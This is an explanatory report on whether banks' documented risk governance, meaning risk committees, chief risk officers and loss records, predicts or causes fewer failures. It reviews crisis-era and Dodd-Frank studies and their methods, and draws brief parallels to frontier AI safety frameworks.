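# Does Documented Risk Governance Predict Fewer Failures? Evidence from Banking and Its Implications for Frontier AI

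## How banks document risk governance and how its effect can be tested

Documented risk governance consists of a firm's risk committees and officers, its written risk policies and control records, and the ratings outsiders give its risk management. Banks have a great deal of it, and their supervisors have asked for it for decades. In the US, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required larger banks to have a board risk committee (directors who oversee risk policy and management) and the largest to appoint a chief risk officer, or CRO (the executive who runs the risk management function). The question is whether banks with more or better documented risk governance suffer fewer losses, scandals and failures. Developers of advanced AI have begun to write similar documents about the dangers of their systems, but they have a much shorter record to learn from.

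JPMorgan Chase had both a board risk committee and a CRO in 2012, as Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) noted. That year its London traders lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives while the bank routinely disregarded breaches of its own risk limits, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013).

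A single bank's record is weak evidence of whether risk governance works, because nobody knows what JPMorgan would have lost without a risk committee. Testing the effect requires a fair comparison across many banks.

### Who does what

The Basel Committee's *Corporate governance* (2026) describes the standard arrangement for risk governance in banks. The Committee is the international body of bank supervisors, and its guidance binds a bank only where a national authority turns it into a rule.

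Banks divide responsibility for risk among "three lines of defence". The first line is the business itself. A corporate bond trading desk, for example, makes money by taking risk, and its managers must identify that risk, measure it and keep it within the bank's limits. The second line consists of the risk management and compliance functions. Risk staff, who bring in no revenue, measure the desk's exposure for themselves and can challenge a decision before the bank commits to it. Compliance staff do a similar job for laws and conduct rules. The third line is internal audit, which checks the other two, so auditors must not help design or run the controls they review.

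The chief risk officer (CRO) heads the risk function. Under Basel Committee guidance, the CRO should not also be the chief financial officer or run a business that earns revenue, should report directly to the board or its risk committee, and should be able to meet directors without other executives present. The board or the committee should approve any dismissal, and the bank should disclose it publicly. These rules all address the difficulty a CRO faces in refusing a profitable desk run by powerful colleagues.

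The board risk committee advises the full board on how much risk to accept and oversees the CRO. The guidance calls for an independent chair, a majority of independent directors, some members with risk management experience, and a review of the bank's risk policies at least once a year. Members serve part-time and have varied backgrounds. Bank Director reported that in 2012 the committee at Fifth Third, a regional US bank, consisted of a former bank regulator, a former senator, a retired finance chief, a restaurant owner and the head of a grocery chain. The CRO sent them a monthly dashboard of risk figures. At KeyCorp, another regional bank, the committee met six times a year. Researchers may record both banks simply as having a risk committee.

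Three federal agencies do most of the outside supervision of banks in the United States. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency supervises national banks, and the Federal Reserve supervises banks' parent companies. The agencies' examiners read a bank's documents, interview its directors and managers, and can order changes. Some supervisors also doubt that formal structures are enough. Robert Burns, then an FDIC official, told Bank Director that a committee and a chief risk officer by themselves "do very little to convince me" that a board is overseeing its bank adequately.

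### What ends up on paper

The board approves a risk appetite statement, which sets out the kinds and amounts of risk the bank will accept. It states some limits as numbers, such as a maximum loss relative to capital, and covers risks such as money laundering and mistreatment of customers in words because numerical limits are hard to set for them. The CRO turns the statement into limits for each business. For example, the bond desk might have to keep its expected loss on a very bad day under $5 million, and a breach should be reported to the CRO and the risk committee.

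Business units also assess their own risks and controls. Under the method in the Basel Committee's *Operational risk* (2026), staff rate a risk before controls, then the strength of the controls, then the remaining risk. For wire transfers, they might rate the initial risk "high", the controls "strong, because two people approve each payment", and the remaining risk "low". Because staff rate their own work, the risk function has to challenge the ratings. The guidance also suggests comparing the ratings with actual losses. A unit that rates its controls as strong but keeps losing money has probably rated them wrongly.

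Loss records are the closest thing banks have to a failure log. Under the Basel Committee's *Standardised approach*, part of its rules on capital, the basic threshold for recording a loss is €20,000, and banks must note the causes, any money recovered and the dates when the event happened, when the bank discovered it and when it reached the accounts. Those dates can be years apart, so a study's results can depend on which one it uses. If a bank hires a good chief risk officer in 2015 who uncovers misconduct from 2012 a year later, losses sorted by discovery date rise after the hire. This is a detection effect, a rise in recorded failures caused by better detection rather than more failures. Banks may also have a reason to record less than they find, because under one version of the Basel Committee formula a bank with high past losses must hold more capital, though national supervisors can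 switch that part off.

Bank examiners also produce their own documents. US supervisors give each bank a confidential rating, called CAMELS, that covers capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. They also send banks written notices of problems they must fix, called Matters Requiring Attention or, if urgent, Matters Requiring Immediate Attention. Curti and Migueis, in *The information value of past losses in operational risk*, counted the open notices about operational risk at 38 large US bank holding companies (the parent companies that own banks). The average was 4.6 per company per quarter, but the median was one.

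A bank's public filings show whether it has a risk committee and often how many times the committee met. Risk limits, self-assessments and examination findings mostly stay confidential, so academics without access to supervisory data test the publicly visible features, which are also the easiest for a bank to adopt just for appearances.

AI developers have rough counterparts to most of these bank documents and bodies. The closest to a risk appetite statement with limits is a frontier safety framework, a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards each capability level requires. The developer's own capability tests resemble self-assessments, and its incident reports resemble loss records. A safety committee of the board corresponds to a risk committee, and an internal safety team to the risk function. Outside evaluators fall somewhere between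 internal auditors and bank examiners, but they usually lack examiners' legal power to see the files.

### What counts as a failure

An operational loss is a loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. The Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk* (RWA means risk-weighted assets, the base for capital requirements) includes fines and legal settlements in this definition but excludes losses from bad strategy or damaged reputation. When a borrower loses his job and can't repay a loan, the bank has a credit loss. A trader's honest bet that goes wrong is a market loss, but a loss from a trader deliberately mispricing a position is operational. It counts as internal fraud, one of the seven types of operational loss event.

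| Basel event type | Everyday example |
|---|---|
| Internal fraud | A teller steals from a customer's account |
| External fraud | A stranger cashes a forged cheque |
| Employment practices and workplace safety | An employee wins a discrimination claim |
| Clients, products and business practices | A branch pushes unsuitable investments on retirees and has to compensate them |
| Damage to physical assets | A flood wrecks a branch |
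| Business disruption and system failures | The payment system goes down for a day |
| Execution, delivery and process management | A clerk types an extra zero into a transfer |

Some types of operational loss are much larger in dollar terms than others. Curti and Migueis counted more than $230 billion in losses at their 38 companies between 2000 and 2017. Clients, products and business practices accounted for 78% of that total, and execution errors for another 13%. A study of total operational losses at large US banks therefore mostly measures how banks treated their customers and markets. The losses are also highly skewed. The average company lost $183 million in a quarter and the median one about $12 million, so a few very large losses can determine a study's result.

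Many studies use other outcomes, and it is easy to read them all as "risk". They differ quite a lot.

- **Stock volatility** is how much a bank's share price moves from day to day. Good surprises raise it as much as bad ones do. A board that trusts its risk figures may also choose to take more risk, in which case volatility goes up and nothing has failed.
- **Tail risk** looks only at the bad end, often as the average return on the worst 5% of days, about 13 trading days a year. Like volatility, it exists only for listed banks, and it reflects what investors feared as well as what went wrong.
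- **Crisis performance** means returns, profits or bad loans in a period such as 2007–2009. However many banks are in the sample, this is one crisis, and a bank may have come through it well because it happened to own few mortgages.
- **Operational losses** are the most direct measure of things going wrong inside the bank, with the recording problems already described.
- **Enforcement actions** are the formal orders and fines that supervisors impose. They depend on who was looking, and a bank with good controls may be the one that finds its own violation and reports it.
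- **Bank failure** is what everyone cares about most. It is also rare, especially among large banks, so there are few cases to learn from.

A governance arrangement could do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Reducing clerical errors would barely affect the share price, for example, and a bank with no operational problems can still fail because of bad loans.

### Three claims that need different data

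The weakest claim is that stronger documented governance is associated with better outcomes. To test it, a researcher needs measures of both for a set of banks, and they can come from the same year. The association can mislead because banks choose much of their governance. Large, complex banks have more use for a risk committee and also more ways to lose money, which would make committees look harmful. Cautious directors may both set up a committee and lend cautiously, which would make the committee look responsible for results that came from the lending.

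For governance to predict failures, knowing a bank's governance this year must improve forecasts of its failures in later years, beyond what easily available facts such as the bank's size already allow. The researcher therefore needs governance data from before the outcome, and ideally a test on banks or years not used to build the model. A predictor does not have to be a cause. Curti and Migueis found that a bank's past operational losses predict its future ones, but wrote, "We do not claim that past losses cause future losses". They think past losses stand in for things that are hard to measure, such as the quality of controls and the bank's risk culture. A supervisor could sensibly use the loss history to decide where to send examiners, even though deleting the history would not prevent future losses.

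The causal claim is that introducing the arrangement reduces failures. Testing it requires an estimate of how the same banks would have fared without the arrangement, and the best source is a change that the banks did not choose. Comparing losses before and after adoption is not enough, because banks often reform after a scandal, and losses tend to fall after an unusually bad year whatever anyone does. A legal mandate helps because it separates mandated adopters, which set up a committee because the law required it, from voluntary adopters, which wanted one. The resulting estimate applies to banks that had preferred not to have a committee, and the effect may differ for banks that wanted one.

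An investor or insurer trying to tell good firms from bad only needs to know whether documented risk governance predicts fewer failures, but a legislator who wants to require a governance structure at every firm needs to know whether that structure causes fewer failures.

### How researchers try to tell them apart

**Regression with controls** is the workhorse. The researcher fits an equation such as

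loss = a + b × governance + c × size + d × other controls + error

and reads off *b*, the difference in losses between banks that differ by one point in governance but match on size and everything else in the equation. Curti and Migueis include assets, the mix of income, profitability, capital and economic conditions, among others. The weakness is whatever the researcher could not measure. Nobody has a column for how willing the chief executive is to hear bad news. Put the governance score a year before the loss and the same equation can support a claim of prediction, but *b* does not become a causal effect.

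**Fixed effects** control for some of the missing variables. A bank fixed effect gives each bank its own baseline, so the researcher compares each bank with itself in other years and its permanent traits drop out. A time fixed effect removes shocks that hit all banks at once, such as a recession. Neither can separate the effects of two changes that happen together at one bank, as when a new chief executive hires a CRO and closes the riskiest desk in the same month. A bank whose governance never changes adds nothing to the estimate of *b*.

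**Difference-in-differences** compares changes between two groups. Suppose a law forces some banks to set up risk committees, while others already have one. The average annual losses in this invented case are:

| | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks the law forced to act | $50 million | $40 million | −$10 million |
| Banks that already had a committee | $30 million | $24 million | −$6 million |

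The law's estimated effect is a $4 million reduction in losses per bank, because losses fell by $10 million at the banks covered by the law (first row) and by $6 million at the others. This estimate assumes that without the law, losses in both groups would have changed by the same dollar amount. To assess that assumption, researchers check whether the groups moved in parallel in earlier years. The conclusion also depends on measuring changes in dollars, since losses fell by exactly 20% in both groups and a researcher who expected equal percentage changes would conclude that the law did nothing.

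**Regression discontinuity** compares banks just below and just above a cut-off. If the law applies only to banks with at least $10 billion in assets, a bank with $9.9 billion and one with $10.1 billion are nearly alike, except that the second must have a committee. If losses rise smoothly with size to $10 million just below the line, then drop to $8 million just above it, the estimated effect is a $2 million reduction. The estimate is unreliable if banks hold their assets down to stay under the line, or if the law attaches other duties to the same figure. There may also be very few banks near the line, and the estimate applies only to those banks, not to one like JPMorgan, whose $2.4 trillion in assets was 240 times the cut-off.

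## Comparisons between banks before and during the 2007–2009 financial crisis

US banks entered the 2007–2009 financial crisis with very different risk functions and suffered very different losses, so economists could compare them. The main result in favour of documented risk governance comes from *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, *Journal of Finance*, 2013). Ellul and Yerramilli scored 72 large bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk functions and found that those with higher scores had smaller extreme losses. Economists who studied other features of governance, such as the independence of directors, mostly found that these did not help in the crisis or were associated with worse results.

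### How a bank gets its score

Ellul and Yerramilli started from the 100 largest US bank holding companies at the end of 2007 and kept the 72 with publicly traded shares, because only those file detailed annual reports with the securities regulator. The 72 held 78% of the banking system's assets. For each year from 1994 to 2009 they searched the company's annual report and proxy statement (the document that goes to shareholders before the annual meeting) for six facts, and contacted the company when its filings fell short. They then combined the six into one number, the Risk Management Index (RMI). Here is how they would code an invented bank:

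| Component | Coding rule | Invented bank |
|---|---|---|
| CRO present | 1 if an officer is responsible for risk across the whole company | 1 |
| CRO executive | 1 if that person is an executive officer | 1 |
| CRO in top five | 1 if that person is among the five highest-paid executives | 0 (ranks eighth) |
| CRO centrality | The CRO's pay, without stock and options, divided by the chief executive's total pay | 0.29 |
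| Risk committee experience | 1 if at least one independent director on the committee has worked in banking or finance | 1 (a member once ran a savings bank) |
| Active risk committee | 1 if the committee met more often than the average committee that year | 0 (met four times, against an average of about five) |

A ratio of 0.29 may be an estimate, because companies disclose pay only for their five best-paid executives. For a CRO outside that group, Ellul and Yerramilli took the fifth executive's ratio and subtracted one percentage point. If the chief executive earns $5 million and the fifth executive $1.5 million, the ratio is 30% and the CRO gets 29%. For a bank with no CRO, they usually based the figure on the finance chief's pay. This is generous to such banks, and the results became stronger when the researchers gave them a zero.

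The "CRO present" component is also defined generously, since it counts a chief credit officer or chief lending officer whose job covers the whole company. By this definition, 40% of the banks had a CRO in 1994 and all of them did by 2008, so by then the component no longer differed between banks.

Ellul and Yerramilli combined the six numbers using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that captures as much as possible of the variation across banks. Measures that tend to rise and fall together get heavier weights, as CRO pay and executive officer status would if banks with well-paid CROs also tended to make them executive officers. The weights therefore reflect which governance features tend to occur together, not which ones prevent losses. The researchers recalculated the weights every year so that a bank's 2005 score used no data from later years. As a result, a bank's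 score can change even if its governance doesn't.

The average RMI score was 0.595, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 0.282. Over 2005 and 2006, Wells Fargo had the highest average, 1.272. Citigroup scored 0.482, and Corus Bankshares came last with 0.144. JPMorgan Chase ranked fifth with 1.178, six years before its London trading loss. The RMI may be poorly suited to predicting that kind of loss, since later research found that it does not predict operational losses.

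All six facts can be observed from outside the bank, and none of them shows whether the CRO ever stopped a trade. Ellul and Yerramilli recognized that banks might appoint risk managers to satisfy supervisors while leaving the real power with the trading desks, and they used the pay and rank components to try to detect this. The data also contain at least one inconsistency. The paper's overall figure for committee experience, 30.7% of observations, is lower than all of its yearly figures, which range from 31.1% to 56.5%, so either the definitions differ or one of the tables is wrong.

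### What high scorers did better

Ellul and Yerramilli related each bank's average RMI in 2005 and 2006 to its results in 2007 and 2008, holding constant its size, profitability, capital, deposits, loans and bad loans in 2006. A bank one standard deviation higher on the index had 10.6% lower tail risk. Their coefficients also imply that its bad loans were lower by roughly half a percentage point of assets and its annual stock return was about 9 percentage points higher. They reported that its return on assets was 89% higher relative to the average, but the average was so low in those two years that this difference was only half a cent per dollar of assets. They urged caution about the sizes of these differences because the test compares different banks with each other in two unusual years.

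Wells Fargo and Citigroup were 0.79 points apart. In the crisis equation, that gap corresponds to an average loss on the worst days that is about 2.3 percentage points smaller at Wells Fargo.

The scores came before the outcomes, so this is evidence of prediction as well as association. The evidence is limited because the researchers fitted the equation to one crisis and did not use it to forecast another, and because none of the outcomes is a bank failure.

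The crisis results show that high-RMI banks did better, but not what they did differently. Strong risk functions might have helped by keeping banks out of risky mortgage securities, and an earlier draft did report that high scorers held fewer of them and traded fewer derivatives. In the published version, the mortgage result shrinks by more than half and loses statistical significance once the equation accounts for the very largest banks holding disproportionately many of these securities. The derivatives result is also insignificant.

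Ellul and Yerramilli also split the index in two. Higher profits in the crisis were associated mainly with the CRO's share of pay. Fewer bad loans, better stock returns and lower tail risk were associated mainly with an experienced board committee that met often.

The longer test covers 1995 to 2010 and relates a bank's RMI in one year to its tail risk in the next. On the worst 5% of days in a year, the average bank's stock fell by 4.7%. With controls for size and other characteristics, a bank one standard deviation higher on the index had 5.4% lower tail risk, a modest difference equivalent to a fall of about 4.4% instead of 4.7%. With fixed effects, which compare each bank with itself, the estimate rose to 13.2%, or a fall of about 4.1%. High scorers' return on assets was also about 16% above the mean of 1.07%. Their stock returns were better only in the crisis years, and the overall link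 with stock returns disappeared with fixed effects.

Without controls, the correlation between RMI and the next year's tail risk is −0.03, indistinguishable from zero. Large banks had both higher scores and bigger extreme losses, and the benefit appears only after controlling for size. This adjustment is legitimate, but it makes the result depend on handling size correctly. Ellul and Yerramilli also chose the largest banks of 2007 and traced them backwards, so a bank that failed or sold itself in 2001 is missing, whatever its risk function looked like.

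### Whom the chief risk officer reports to

The RMI does not record whether the CRO reports to the board or to the chief executive. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, collected this and other information for 2006 and compared the stock returns of 372 US banks from July 2007 to December 2008. The average return was −38%. Neither a CRO on the executive board nor a dedicated board risk committee made a detectable difference to returns.

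Reporting lines were available for only 85 of the banks, mostly larger ones. Among these, banks whose CRO reported directly to the board had returns 24 percentage points higher than comparable banks, and those whose CRO reported to the chief executive had returns 28 points lower. These differences are huge and fit the usual advice about CRO independence, but they rest on seven banks in the first group and six in the second, in an equation with sixteen explanatory variables. Two or three unusual banks could produce much of the result. Aebi and colleagues wrote that they had no valid way to correct for unmeasured differences between banks. For example, a board that asks its CRO to report to it directly may already have been worried about risk.

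In their smaller sample, having a risk committee was associated with a return 31 points lower, and each meeting the committee held in 2006 was associated with a return about 5 points higher. Taken literally, these estimates imply that a committee had to meet seven times a year to be better than no committee, and the average one met about four times. This agrees with Ellul and Yerramilli's finding that board oversight mattered in the crisis when the committee was experienced and active. Studies that record only whether a committee exists would not capture how active it is.

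The two teams also report very different figures for how common CROs were. In 2006, 96% of Ellul and Yerramilli's banks had a CRO or equivalent, and 57% had one with executive rank. Aebi and colleagues found a CRO on the executive board at 13% of their banks, and at 36% of the larger ones. Their sample contains many small banks, and they counted fewer job titles as CROs. Researchers reading the same kind of filing can therefore disagree about who counts as a CRO.

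### Why well-governed banks did worse

Other studies tested whether banks did better in the crisis if they scored well on standard measures of good corporate governance, which economists had developed for companies of all kinds. Most found that these banks did worse.

In *Banks and the Global Credit Crisis*, Beltratti and Stulz (2012) found that large banks with more shareholder-friendly boards did significantly worse than the rest. They measured this quality with the Corporate Governance Quotient, a commercial score. Their sample had 164 banks in 31 countries, each with more than $50 billion in assets, according to slides by Stulz (2012), *Why did some banks perform better during the credit crisis?* Aebi and colleagues report that the board comparison covered 98 banks and that the average return for the full sample was −51%. The published paper, *The Credit Crisis around the Globe* (2012),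 adds that the banks with more shareholder-friendly boards had not been safer beforehand and cut their lending more during the crisis.

Stulz's slides also compare two groups of banks. The group whose shares gained more in 2006 lost more in the crisis. It gained 39% and then lost 85%, while the other group gained 26% and then lost 15%. The slides label the groups as the top and bottom quarters by 2006 performance, but such a wide gap in crisis losses suggests that the banks may have been ranked by those losses instead.

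*Corporate Governance in the 2007-2008 Financial Crisis* (Erkens, Hung and Matos, 2012) examined 296 financial firms from 30 countries. Firms with more independent boards and more institutional shareholders, such as pension and mutual funds, had worse stock returns during the crisis. *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014) found that US banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the crisis. These banks performed slightly better than others before the crisis and much worse during it. In the paper's 2010 draft, the link between expertise and worse performance during the crisis was stronger at larger banks.

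Aebi and colleagues included similar measures in their study of 372 banks. Crisis returns were 3.8 percentage points lower at banks with ten percentage points more directors from banking or insurance, 3.2 points lower at banks with ten points more independent directors, and 2.4 points lower at banks where large shareholders held ten points more of the shares. The estimate for independent directors is only borderline significant. These differences are small compared with the average loss of 38%, but all three are in the opposite direction from what we would expect if these features protected banks.

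Not every study links independent boards to worse performance. Aebi and colleagues report that Cornett, McNutt and Tehranian studied about 300 US banks and found that those with more independent boards performed better during the crisis. Adams and Mehran (2008) used 34 years of data and found no relationship between board independence and a bank's market value relative to its assets. Independent directors do not seem to have reliably helped banks, and the evidence that they hurt is suggestive.

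Independent directors, meaning those independent of the bank's managers, could hurt because they are supposed to make managers serve shareholders. Bank shareholders may want more risk than depositors or taxpayers do. Suppose a bank has $100 in assets, of which $95 came from insured depositors and $5 from shareholders. A cautious strategy will leave it with $101 for certain, so shareholders will have $6 after depositors are repaid. A risky strategy will leave it with $110 or $88, with equal probability. Shareholders then have $15 or nothing, an average of $7.50, and if the bank ends up with $88, the deposit insurer has to cover the $7 shortfall. The risky strategy is worse overall, since it leaves the bank with an average of $99 rather than $101, but it is better for shareholders, so a board that does its conventional duty will choose it. Insured depositors have no reason to object, since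 they get their money back either way.

Beltratti and Stulz favour a related but milder explanation. Before the crisis, the market rewarded certain risks, shareholder-friendly boards pushed their banks to take them, and the risks then turned out far worse than anyone expected. Some executives seem to have believed in what they were doing. By Stulz's count, James Cayne held $1,062 million in equity of Bear Stearns and Richard Fuld held $911.5 million in Lehman Brothers, the two investment banks that collapsed in 2008. Under either explanation, good governance from the shareholders' point of view gives no reason to expect a safer bank, and Stulz asks in his slides why the Dodd-Frank Act included governance measures at all.

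Stock returns are also a flawed measure of failure. Erkens and colleagues attributed part of their result to firms with more independent boards raising more new equity during the crisis. Issuing shares at crisis prices hurts existing shareholders but makes the firm's debts safer. A regulator would probably approve of that decision, but it counts as bad performance in the study.

The RMI result and these findings can both be true, because a shareholder-friendly board makes it harder for managers to ignore shareholders, whereas a high RMI is supposed to mean that traders find it harder to ignore the risk staff. But they are in tension on one point. A bank earns a higher RMI if an independent director on its risk committee has worked in finance, yet Minton and colleagues found that financial expertise among independent directors was associated with more risk and worse performance during the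 crisis. This may be because a former banker on the risk committee has the job of looking for trouble, while one elsewhere on the board may be there to help the bank grow. None of these studies tested this explanation.

### Do cautious banks simply choose strong risk functions?

The main objection to the RMI result is that a cautious culture may explain both a bank's high score and its low losses. Ellul and Yerramilli call this the business model channel. They contrast it with a hedging channel, in which banks that plan to take more risk build stronger risk functions. Hedging would make risk functions look less useful than they are, because the riskiest banks would have the strongest ones.

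Some evidence supports the hedging explanation: banks with less capital and bigger derivatives trading operations had higher scores. But the study's most direct test points to culture. Banks with above-median tail risk in 1998, when bank stocks fell sharply during the Russian financial crisis, had scores 0.075 points lower than similar banks over the next eleven years, and did not raise them any faster. If banks learned from losses, those that suffered most should have strengthened their risk functions most. Stulz, working with Fahlenbrach and Prilmeier, found that for large banks, each percentage point of lower return in 1998 predicted a return one point lower in the 2007–2008 crisis. As the objection claims, something durable about a bank seems to drive its losses, and weak risk functions go along with it.

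Ellul and Yerramilli offer several replies. In the table, −0.010 means that the average fall on a bank's worst days was one percentage point smaller for a bank one point higher on the RMI. As a rule of thumb, an estimate should be at least about twice the size of its standard error to be confidently distinguished from zero.

| Test, 1995–2010 unless noted | Estimated effect on tail risk | Standard error |
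|---|---|---|
| Controls only | −0.009 | 0.004 |
| Separate baseline for each size group | −0.010 | 0.004 |
| Separate baseline for each bank | −0.022 | 0.010 |
| Same, with index weights fixed over time | −0.011 | 0.007 |
| Same, with a seventh component and yearly weights | −0.010 | 0.007 |
| Instrumental variable, 2001–2010 | −0.021 | 0.012 |
| Dynamic model | −0.097 | 0.014 |

All of these tests use the previous year's RMI to explain a given year's tail risk, so that year's losses can't have caused the score. But a bank's culture was present in both years and could still explain both the score and the tail risk.

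Comparing each bank with its own baseline is a much better way to account for culture, because a permanently cautious culture then drops out of the comparison. The estimate of −0.022 is statistically significant, but Ellul and Yerramilli's *Internet Appendix for “Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk”* (2012) shows that it is fragile. When the index weights are fixed over the whole period, the estimate halves to −0.011 and is no longer distinguishable from zero. The same happens when the index includes a seventh component, for whether the main management risk committee reports to the board. The CRO's pay share and the quality of board oversight, tested separately, are not significant either. Adding ten investment banks, including Bear Stearns and Lehman, gives a borderline estimate of −0.014 with a standard error of 0.007. The paper's main text describes the results with the alternative indexes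 as "qualitatively similar", which is true of the crisis results and the comparisons between banks but a stretch for the comparison of each bank with itself, the one that bears on culture.

The likely reason is that banks' scores change little relative to each other. In one of the paper's equations, the identity of the bank, the year and the control variables together explain 95% of the variation in RMI. Comparing each bank with itself relies on the remaining 5%, some of which may come from the yearly changes in weights. Ellul and Yerramilli had a good reason to use yearly weights, since fixed weights use information from later years, which matters for forecasting. But for learning what happens when a bank strengthens its risk function, it is better if the score changes only when the bank does.

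A bank's culture can also change, for example under a new chief executive, and a permanent baseline for each bank does not account for such changes. To address this, Ellul and Yerramilli used an instrumental variable, something that affects a bank's RMI but has no other connection to its risk. They chose the average rise in RMI between 1998 and 2000 among other banks of similar size, reasoning that a bank strengthened its risk function partly because similar banks were doing so, whatever its own taste for risk. The estimate, −0.021, is close to the one with bank baselines but significant only at the weaker 10% level.

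I doubt that the instrument is related to losses only through banks' risk functions, because banks of similar size had other things in common. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 loosened restrictions on what banks could do, and larger banks were probably better placed to use the new freedom, which could have affected their later losses directly. The instrument also has one fixed value for each bank. The researchers therefore could not combine it with bank baselines, so a lasting difference in culture between size groups could still bias the results.

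The dynamic model adds the bank's tail risk in the two previous years because past losses might drive both the current score and current risk. Its estimate of −0.097 is implausibly large, since it implies that a one-standard-deviation increase in RMI cuts tail risk by more than half, compared with 5% to 13% in the simpler equations. Ellul and Yerramilli also report a p-value of 1.000 on a check of the model's instruments and treat this as a pass. Econometricians usually read a p-value that high as a warning that the model has too many instruments for the check to detect a problem.

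Ellul and Yerramilli claim less than their title might suggest. They argue that changing risk preferences cannot explain the whole result, but concede that it is "very difficult to empirically distinguish" the effect of the risk function from the effect of the preferences behind it. Across banks, the association between a high RMI and lower tail risk holds up well, and pre-crisis scores helped predict which banks would suffer. These data can't show whether a bank with an aggressive culture would become safer by promoting its CRO and adding committee meetings, because almost no bank in the sample did so against its own inclination.

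## What happened when US law required risk committees and chief risk officers

The Dodd-Frank Act forced some banks to change their risk governance, and Ellul and Yerramilli's data had no such group. Two research teams compared these banks with banks that had already made the same changes by choice, and neither found that mandated committees lowered risk. A European rule introduced in 2007 seems to have worked better. It required banks to hold capital against operational losses, and many of them first had to satisfy a supervisor that they managed operational risk well. Their losses then fell sharply compared with those of US banks, although that comparison has serious weaknesses.

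### Which banks had to change

The Act, which Congress passed in July 2010, required every publicly traded bank holding company with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on its board. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) lists the main requirements. The committee had to be separate from the board's other committees, have an independent chair and meet at least once a quarter. All its members had to understand risk management, and at least one had to be an expert.

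Companies with at least $50 billion also needed a CRO, who had to have experience in assessing a bank's risks and report to both the chief executive and the committee. The Federal Reserve added this requirement, which the Act did not spell out, in regulations it finished in March 2014. The larger companies had to comply by January 1, 2015, and those between $10 billion and $50 billion had until July 1. In May 2018, Congress raised the threshold for committees to $50 billion.

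Many banks already had a risk committee by the time the Act passed. Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, found committees at 20% of banks above $10 billion in 2003, more than 45% from 2007 and more than 90% from 2014. The mandate therefore works as a natural experiment. It forced some banks to act and required little new of others, while both groups went through the same economic recovery and faced many of the same new rules.

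Two problems with this experiment make the effect of a risk committee look smaller than it is. First, some of the banks required to set up a committee would probably have done so anyway. By 2018, 54% of banks below $10 billion had one, up from under 3% in 2003, although the law never required it of them. Second, the mandate may have only moved existing work from one committee to another at some banks. Chronopoulos, Rempoutsika and Wilson (2023), in *Audit Committee Oversight and Bank Financial Reporting Quality*, study the same provision as a rule that made banks separate risk oversight from their audit committees. A bank whose audit committee already reviewed its risk limits changed less than one whose directors had never looked at them.

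### Mandated adopters did not become safer

*Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test. It uses difference-in-differences and regression discontinuity on data from 2005 to 2018.

In the first method, the treated banks were those above the size threshold that had no committee when the Act passed, and the control banks were those above it that already had one. The 2019 version, whose data end in 2015, had 14 treated and 38 control banks for committees, and only 4 treated and 19 control banks for CROs. The researchers left out the years in which a treated bank was preparing to comply, so for a bank that set up its committee in 2012, they compared the years up to 2010 with the years from 2013.

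Share prices became much less volatile after 2010 at both groups of banks, largely because the financial crisis was over. Volatility fell slightly more at the control banks, which had not needed to add anything, so the difference-in-differences estimate shows no benefit from the new committees. A simple before-and-after comparison would have made the committees look effective.

The second method was a comparison of banks on either side of the $10 billion line, with assets between $3 billion and $17 billion. In the 2019 version, the banks above the line had slightly lower volatility, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Company-run stress tests, in which banks simulate how they would fare in a severe recession, also began at $10 billion. Any effect from these tests should have made the banks above the line safer, so they are unlikely to explain the lack of a clear benefit.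 The method was not useful for studying CROs because only three banks near the $50 billion line met the criteria.

The four researchers summarised all their results in *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions*, a post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog. They ran 120 versions of the analysis, using five measures of risk: stock volatility, tail risk, estimated chance of default, bad loans and use of derivatives. The mandated committee or CRO was associated with significantly lower risk in 3% of the versions and significantly higher risk in 14%. In the other 83%, the effect was not statistically significant.

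Even if the mandate had no effect, we would expect 5% of tests at the 5% significance level to come out significant, half of them in each direction. The summary does not give the significance level, so the table shows the expected number of significant results at the two most common levels.

| | Significantly lower risk | Significantly higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Expected by chance, 5% level | 3 of 120 | 3 of 120 |
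| Expected by chance, 10% level | 6 of 120 | 6 of 120 |
| Actual result | about 4 | about 17 |

The number of results showing lower risk is what chance alone would produce, while the number showing higher risk is well above that. This excess would be strong evidence that the mandate backfired if the 120 tests were independent, but they reuse the same banks and years, and some of the measures, such as volatility and tail risk, move together. If the 120 were really ten tests, each run in twelve slightly different ways, a single fluke would produce twelve significant results.

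In the 2019 version, volatility rose by 23% of its median value at the four banks that had to appoint a CRO, relative to the control banks. This apparent harm probably arose because the control banks' volatility had jumped more during the crisis, so it had further to fall afterwards. Suppose daily volatility fell from 6% in the crisis to 2% afterwards at control banks, and from 5% to 2% at treated banks. The method would show the mandate raising volatility by one percentage point even if it had no effect. Without the data from 2008 and 2009, the CRO effect was no longer significant.

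These results make a large benefit unlikely, but a small one could easily have gone undetected. In Ellul and Yerramilli's study, a bank with a Risk Management Index one standard deviation higher had about 5% lower tail risk, and a sample of 14 treated banks is probably too small to detect a difference of that size. The two studies also measured different things. Ellul and Yerramilli scored how senior the CRO was and how active the committee was, while Balasubramanyan and colleagues mainly recorded whether a bank had a committee and an executive with "risk" in the title. They could check three of the five requirements for committees, but not whether the members understood risk management or whether one was an expert. A mandate can lead banks to appoint a CRO without giving the CRO influence, which would fit both sets of results.

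The comparison also assumes that the rest of the Dodd-Frank Act affected both groups equally, which is doubtful. Banks that already had committees tended to be larger and more complex, so the Federal Reserve's stress tests and the Volcker rule, which restricts banks' trading for their own profit, probably affected them more. If those reforms made the control banks safer, the comparison could miss a modest benefit of the new committees at the treated banks.

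The outcomes are a further limit, since none of the five measures counts frauds, fines or control failures.

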